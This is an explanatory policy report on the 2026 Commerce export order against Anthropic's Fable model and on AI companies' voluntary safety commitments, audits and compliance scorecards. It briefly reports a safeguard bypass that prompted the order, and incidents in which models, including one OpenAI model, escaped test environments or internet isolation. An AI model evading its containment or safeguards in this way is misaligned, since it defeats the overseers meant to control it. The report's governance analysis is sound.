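Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology. If Fable gave someone in Minsk the information needed to develop a hacking tool that the export rules cover, Anthropic would arguably have exported that information. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

It would support a control on a narrow class of answers. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers could help someone build. A Brazilian teacher asking Fable to write a quiz would get no controlled technology, but the order still barred her.

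To justify banning all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would have to rest on this kind of preventive argument, and he notes that the parties disagreed about whether the filters could do this. If a simple trick reliably defeated the filters, blocking everyone might have been the only safe response for a few days. If the trick worked only in rare cases and exposed flaws that other models could also find, a ban on one company's models would have achieved little. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

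The theory is also weak because most of the dangerous answers did not exist yet on June 12. A model generates an answer only when someone asks for it. Commerce was restricting the possibility that foreigners would obtain such answers later, and under BIS's own guidance, potential access is not a release.

### Access to a running model

Most of the activity that Lutnick restricted was ordinary use, in which a customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. Under BIS's 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing, using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions when they built their foreign businesses. The opinions were still on BIS's website on June 30, according to Mayer Brown.

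The best argument on the other side comes from distillation, the use of a model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If a customer can extract much of what makes a model valuable by asking enough questions, Commerce could argue that access eventually amounts to a transfer of the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot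 one.

This analogy is limited because the exclusion covers only transfers to foreigners inside the United States. Emailing object code to someone in Berlin is still an export. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that it doesn't send them a copy of the model in any form.

Distillation also takes a huge number of queries, so it gives Commerce little reason to cut off people who ask a few questions a day. Limits on bulk use and identity checks on the heaviest customers would address distillation directly. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* described the underlying mismatch between export rules, which were made for separate transfers of an identifiable item, and a frontier model, which is a service anyone can call at any time.

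When BIS restricted Chinese companies' rentals of American chips in November, it could have used the June theory again and declared that remote access to an item is an export. Instead, it regulated the delivery and use of the chips. This suggests that BIS doubts the theory or would prefer not to defend it in a major rule, though it may simply have wanted the lower legal risk.

Other laws would not have worked much better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, reaches further than export law in some ways, and the Treasury Department has used it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But it forbids controls on "informational materials," a category that might include a model's answers. A 2019 executive order on communications technology targeted foreign products entering the United States. Within export law, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS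 could publish a temporary classification under a holding category called 0Y521, once it identifies the technical features of models that concern it. Other developers could then check whether their models are covered.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the power that Lutnick assumed it had. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add remote access to the transactions BIS can license, alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach a controlled item from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign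 policy.

Supporters of the bill have mostly talked about chips in overseas data centers, as the advocacy group FDD Action does in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the bill's wording is broader. Model weights on a server in Virginia are plausibly an item, so a foreigner who used the model from Toronto, or from an apartment in San Francisco, could be accessing it remotely. Commerce would no longer have to show that anything was released to that person.

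Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. This fairly describes what most people believed, but it is weaker as a legal argument, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency already has, and one chamber's vote does not change the meaning of a 2018 law.

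The bill would do less to improve the process. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but it would not need their approval. A private letter to one company is arguably not a regulation, so a future secretary might be able to repeat the events of June 12 without telling the committees first. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and had not become law when BIS issued its November rule.

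### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the government on June 23. It had been building Fable into its products and employed developers who worked from Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime.

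Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, that no existing classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The first argument concerns the meaning of "release" and had a real chance of succeeding. The second is weaker than it sounds, because is-informed letters do not require a classification.

A customer, rather than Anthropic, brought the case that tested the government's theory. Anthropic complied with the order while negotiating with the department that had issued it, and a lawsuit might have made a quick settlement harder.

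Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after the government lifted the controls, so the case set no precedent. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process," according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Future plaintiffs would face similar difficulties. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Plaintiffs can still claim that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But if the government lifts each order within a few weeks, a court may never rule on those claims.

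### Who judged the risk?

In July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global, he said an is-informed letter does not require the same review by other departments as a license application. More departments would therefore have reviewed an application to let one Canadian hospital use Mythos than reviewed the decision to cut off all foreigners.

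Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI, the department's AI testing center, was responsible for assessments.

This division of labor is reasonable in principle, since BIS licensing officers know about shipping routes and foreign buyers, and CAISI employs people who can test a model. But CAISI already had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet three days after the launch Commerce decided the model was too dangerous for any foreigner to use. The testers may have missed the bypass, or found something like it and judged the risk acceptable. Officials above them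 may also have disagreed with their judgment.

Anthropic had said at the launch that people would probably find more bypasses, so CAISI could have missed one without being incompetent. It would be much more worrying if officials had acted without asking CAISI how serious this bypass was. The House members asked which evaluations supported the order, who had prepared them, and whether other public models had the same capability. They requested a response by June 26, which was also the day of Lutnick's second letter.

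There is a good case for letting the government act first and explain later. If the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said, waiting for public comments or even the normal 90-day licensing process would have been far too slow. Other agencies also have emergency powers, but their actions often get a prompt review afterward. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's operating certificate in an emergency, the airline can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, which must decide within 60 days. Anthropic's main recourse was to send technical staff to meet with officials almost every day.

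Five Democratic senators raised these problems in an August 3 letter to six senior officials, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published. They asked what standards and legal authorities the administration would use to restrict a model, and which agencies would judge the risk. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, and what notice, deadlines and appeals a company could expect. The senators wanted a reply within 30 days.

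In one of their nine questions, the senators asked what authority officials rely on when they tell a developer facing an export control or other penalty to modify a model, and how officials record these requests. Anthropic made its promises about future releases and added its safeguards while Commerce still had the power to keep Fable offline. The changes may well have been sensible, but the public cannot tell which of them the government required, or whether it would require the same of another developer.

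The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models, citing a blacklisted Chinese AI laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the shutdown. One company's share price is weak evidence, but a hospital or bank abroad that lost Fable without notice on a Friday evening has an obvious reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, and Chinese developers make the best downloadable models.

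The order came ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for testing models before release and said that the system should not be read as a licensing requirement. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they bypass the executive order's process. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) had drawn a similar lesson from the case, and said that the real question for the industry was how voluntary the review is.

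## What have AI companies promised governments?

Federal officials usually ask AI companies for promises rather than issuing orders like the Commerce Department's to Anthropic. The leading developers have signed three main sets of promises: at the Biden White House in 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and with Trump in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. Microsoft and Amazon signed the first two but are not among the six companies in the latest accord.

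| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 7 companies in July, 8 more in September | 16 companies from several countries | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| Main promises | Test models before release, protect weights, report capabilities, label AI-generated content | Set limits on severe risks, publish a safety framework, stop if a model cannot stay within the limits | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
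| Deadline | None | Framework due by February 2025 | None at signing; dates added on December 3 |
| Who checks | Outside testers the company picks | Nobody in particular | An auditor the company hires, then its board |
| What the government receives | Information about risks | More detail than the public, "as appropriate" | Nothing specified |
| Legal penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

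Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made matching commitments that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what new models could and could not do, and encourage outsiders to report flaws.

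Much of the wording was vague. Companies said they would "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and each other, and would "invest in" cybersecurity, which even a small expense would satisfy. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier," with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" meant July 2023, these promises cover nearly every serious model today, but if it means the frontier at the time of each release, they don't cover the world's second-best model. Nobody was responsible for deciding which reading was right.

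The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. In its fact sheet on the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House called the promises "a critical step" and said it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order three months later, but Trump revoked it, and Congress never passed the legislation.

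### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the Seoul summit, hosted by Britain and South Korea, each company that signed the voluntary safety commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

In its framework, a company would set thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable unless reduced. It would explain how it planned to keep its models below them and what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." Neither the 2023 commitments nor the 2026 accord includes such a promise.

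Each company sets its own thresholds. If a developer promises not to release a model that gives a novice "significant" help in making a biological weapon, its own staff decide what counts as significant, run the tests and interpret the results. They can also redraft the threshold if a model comes close to it. The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations but not to be bound by them. They can also keep details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

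### The September 2026 accord

News reports use two names for the accord. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The date, signatories and terms are identical, so these are the formal title and the more popular name of one document. Trump posted it on Truth Social. It is two pages long, with the companies' promises on one page and the signatures on the other.

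They agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
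3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Covering training improves on 2023, when companies mainly promised to test models before release. Mascellino noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company that checks a model only just before release would be too late to prevent such incidents.

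The accord is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it contains no threshold for unacceptable risk. The auditor only has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to catch 60% of requests for help with hacking, and the filter catches 60%, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended.

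Reporters also differ on how firm the promises are. Webindia123 says the companies "must" set up these layers, while Mascellino says they "should". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes them as recommendations. The clearest promise comes at the end, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

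Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal effect, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the promises. Companies might still feel some pressure to keep them, since breaking one risks angering an administration that buys their products and has already taken a rival's models offline. But that pressure depends on how much the president cares, and the next president may feel no obligation to maintain it.

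Elon Musk signed for the sixth company, but reports differ on which company he represented. webindia123 and Mascellino list him under xAI, whereas TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists him under SpaceX. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so both names refer to the same AI business. The Jerusalem Post reported that the White House named SpaceX in its December 3 statement, so SpaceX is the better answer. The independent committee would presumably come from SpaceX's board, which also oversees the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

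Jensen Huang signed the promise for Nvidia and resigned about six weeks later. Nvidia still took part in the December 3 meeting, which is a good sign that the company regards the promise as its own and not just Huang's.

### Which promises can an outsider check?

The public can check only part of most of these promises. For example, anyone can look up whether a company published a safety framework on time, but finding out whether its engineers follow the framework requires access to the company.

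| Promise | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Whether it exists and when it appeared | Whether staff follow it |
| Report a model's capabilities and limits (2023) | The published report | Results the company left out |
| Use outside testers (2023) | Testers' own accounts, if their contracts allow them | How much time and access they had |
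| Protect unreleased weights (2023) | Thefts that become public | Everything else about security |
| Keep risks below thresholds (2024) | Very little | Test results and internal decisions |
| Hire an auditor (2026) | The auditor's name, if the company announces it | The fee, the scope and the findings |
| Give a board committee oversight (2026) | Who sits on it, if the company discloses that | What it reads and decides |

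The promises that outsiders can check mostly concern documents, appointments and dates. These are also the easiest to keep, so a company could keep all of them and still be careless with its models. Promises that are harder to check and keep are still useful, because an engineer who sees her employer ignore its own threshold can point to the public promise it broke, and a journalist can ask the company about that specific promise.

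### The task force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for putting the accord into practice, as well as for the broader work that its charter requires by mid-February 2027. Gold reported that the study the Force commissioned from the president's science advisers will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest to what the companies promised.

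The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and update their safety standards as models improve. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), task force chair Jay Clayton may let industry leaders go further and create a self-regulatory organization to set standards.

Clayton knows this kind of organization well because he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. The SEC oversees FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join and gives the SEC power over its rules. An AI organization without legal backing would have far less power, because a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

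On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has to do:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

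These dates give companies deadlines they can miss, which the accord itself does not. On January 1, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are.

Oddly, though, the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check the companies against. An auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be judging its own work. The board committees are also supposed to meet by the end of January, when an auditor hired on December 31 will have had only a month to examine an extremely complicated product. Most of the directors will probably have to rely on the company's own account. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

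### Who hires the auditors, and who reads their reports?

*Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) notes that the accord names no auditors. Each company will choose and pay its own. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap because nobody has defined who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow audit scope and then issues a favorable report.

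Financial auditing shows how badly things can go when companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but a 2002 law bans those auditors from selling their clients most kinds of consulting, has independent directors choose the auditor, and created a board that inspects audit firms. No such law covers AI audits under the accord. The accord has auditors report to independent directors, but it doesn't clearly let those directors choose the auditors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who serves as the directors who would review the company's safety.

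There is experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a 2013 study, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution.

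The six companies could try the same thing by paying into a common fund and letting CAISI assign the auditors. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could check the first one's work by putting a probe in the same smokestack. Few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them already work with the developers.

The auditors also need a standard, which the accord does not supply. One candidate is AIUC-1, which the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 Fortune 500 executives, Deutscher reported. AIUC and the American accountants' association now offer it alongside SOC 2, an established type of report on how a company protects its customers' data. The combination includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents, according to Desai. That could help a bank decide whether to buy an AI agent, but checking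 a model that is still in training, and that only its developer can run, is a rather different task.

Outside review also takes two kinds of skill. An accountant can check whether a company followed its procedures and kept the evidence, but may not be able to tell whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator," so a company can hire either. A developer could choose an accounting firm and never have an outsider test its model under the accord, although CAISI might still test it under a separate agreement.

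The company's board committee reads the report. Neither the four layers nor the December schedule requires the company to publish it or send it to the government. The companies expect the audits to give the public confidence, but the public may learn only that an audit took place. For an overseer that mainly lacks information, the missing disclosure requirement is the accord's most serious weakness. The task force could easily fix this by asking for a copy of every report and of the auditor's contract, which would show what the company had asked the auditor to leave out.

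Many of the people calling for stricter audits sell them. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by an auditor and published by Federal News Network, makes a similar plea and argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being "undercut" by careless ones. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) encourages boards to oversee AI more actively, and comes from EY, which sells audits and advice to companies.

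Their commercial interest does not make them wrong about conflicts of interest, which they understand better than most people, but it probably affects which remedies they favor. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. All of these would help, but most would also favor established firms over new competitors, and none would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor.

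### Are promises a reasonable place to start?

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers can reduce the risks, according to Duball. The race is the most important part of his argument, because a company that delays a launch by three months on an auditor's instructions bears the loss alone if its rivals go ahead, while everyone shares the benefit. A promise without a penalty is weakest in this situation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

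The accord also contains few new commitments. Deutscher reported that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices, and that such safeguards do not always work. OpenAI, for example, has had a board committee on safety since 2024, but one of its models got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are so complex that they are hard for outsiders to examine. That complexity is a reason to hire experts, and if it rules out government inspectors, it should also rule out the accord's auditors.

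The main argument for starting with promises is speed. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in AI had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, Duball reported. Six companies can quickly agree on a page of text and revise it when the models change. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

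Voluntary promises have sometimes become law. In September 2025 California enacted a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, much as companies had promised to do in Seoul. Most of the leading companies had already written one by then, so legislators had examples to work from and it was hard for the companies to claim that the task was impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with a binding law.

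The federal record is much less encouraging. The Biden administration also presented its commitments as a step toward legislation, but three years later the companies signed another set. The accord would be a more convincing start if the task force read the first round of audit reports and used them to draft a legal standard.

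## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Companies have mostly kept the promises that involve publishing something, but it is much harder to tell whether they have kept the others. Researchers have scored the leading developers several times since 2025, usually with poor results. These scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a low score can mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept the promise without telling anyone how.

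### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only material the company had released by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the other cases.

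The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies did best on labeling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. That average includes eight companies that made no models that produce audio or images, most of which got full marks because they had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies also reported what their models could do, an easy promise to keep because these reports also help advertise the models.

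The companies scored worst on securing model weights. They had promised to store unreleased weights securely, limit access to staff who needed it and watch for insider threats, but 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. The figures differ because Palantir is credited with all three practices in one table and with none in the text. Either average is the lowest for any commitment.

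These scores do not show that the weights are poorly protected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing too much about security could weaken it, and that some signatories largely do not develop models. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three practices, so the other developers could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since made similar agreements, so this part of the record has improved. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues counted only information beyond what companies had made public. The commitment's wording supports either reading.

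The study also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models and published the results would have scored well without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway. The September 2026 accord does not require this.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

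The main promise at Seoul, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, was easier to check. Ten of the 16 original signatories had published one by the deadline, several only days before it, and xAI's was a draft.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more companies joined after the summit. Counts of the signatories therefore differ. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers 20 signatories in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve had published a safety framework. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Z.ai.

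A company could publish its framework on time and still leave out something it had promised to include. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. As of June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were 16 months late, and neither had faced a penalty under the commitments.

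### What the frameworks require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These numbers are less bad than they look, because nobody has decades of experience in running a frontier AI company safely. Even a framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score only a little over 50%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, but it published its reasoning for each score, so readers can check for favoritism.

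Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. Nine of the 12 had no process for finding kinds of risk they had not already listed. The median score on measures against losing control of a model was 6%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate," which let companies decide later whether to pause.

Under several frameworks, a company judges its model partly by what competitors are doing. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. If one company released a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, a second could argue that its own equally dangerous model adds little risk because the first is already available, and a third would have an even easier case. Each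 decision might be defensible, but together they would remove the limit the frameworks are supposed to set.

Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had also made other parts of its framework vaguer. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that would review decisions, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function." The company may have had good reasons, but without a published explanation outsiders cannot tell whether the change improved or weakened the framework.

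### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence collected through June 3. The index covers safety practices in general, including many that no company had promised a government it would adopt. It has 37 indicators in six areas, and the experts chose how to weight the indicators within each area.

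Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. This table compares the results for the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
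| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Stopping in that situation was the only Seoul commitment that could have required them to give up a product.

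The institute also asked companies what they would tell governments about serious incidents and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. This is compatible with its 2023 promise only because that promise was weak, committing OpenAI to "work toward" sharing information about such risks.

There are reasons to be careful with these grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its graders share its concerns. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to do either without breaking a promise. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes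 developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair criticism of some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised.

### Three disputed promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. It had earlier described the March version as an experimental release, with documentation to follow when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, so any danger the report might have revealed was already present. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release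 experimental, the promise to report does little to ensure that safety information is published before people start using the model.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, its framework had committed it to sharing such results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release.

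That month xAI also replaced its draft framework with a final version that dropped specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The draft had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the final version says only that the company "may" do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. xAI was free to revise a draft, but removing the thresholds just after Grok 4 had exceeded them raises the suspicion that xAI removed them for that reason.

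The dispute over Anthropic concerns a promise it openly withdrew. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

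One of the index's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, had at least explained itself at length. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but every other leading developer can make the same one, and if they all do, none of them will stop. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, both wanted several well-resourced companies in different countries to stop at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. No company can meet that condition alone, so their position is closer to a request for a treaty than to a voluntary commitment.

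### Scoring what companies disclose

Most of these scorecards rate companies on what they publish about their security. A developer that publishes a detailed security policy but lets its engineers carry model weights around on laptops would therefore score higher than one that keeps its weights on isolated machines and searches everyone who enters the building, but publishes nothing about these measures.

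Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate companies with strong practices and little documentation, and overrate those with detailed promises and poor follow-through. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and it had to assume that official company reports were true. Its information on whether companies had put their Seoul frameworks into practice also came partly from the companies. For example, Anthropic reported in the survey that most of its safeguards were fully in place.

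Rankings depend on which documents a researcher reads. Stelling and colleagues score Meta slightly above Google DeepMind when they read only the frameworks, because Meta describes specific ways its models could cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind does considerably better in the index, which also counts safety research and testing. Neither result is wrong, but an official could not tell from either which company was more likely to release a dangerous model.

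The scorecards are still useful for detecting missing documents and weakened wording. Outsiders learned from them about Mistral's missing framework and xAI's deleted thresholds. They also put pressure on companies to disclose more, but some of that pressure is to produce better paperwork, since a company can raise its score considerably through better writing alone.

### What happened when researchers could measure results

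Promises about pollution are easier to evaluate. Since 1987, federal law has required larger American factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. Factories estimate many of these amounts themselves, but they must report them even if they haven't joined a voluntary program. Researchers can therefore compare the releases of companies that made a promise with those of companies that did not.

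The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1988, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes of good practice in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the federal Toxics Release Inventory to compare members' plants with similar plants owned by nonmembers. They found that the companies that joined tended to pollute more than others of their size and type of business, and that after the program began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

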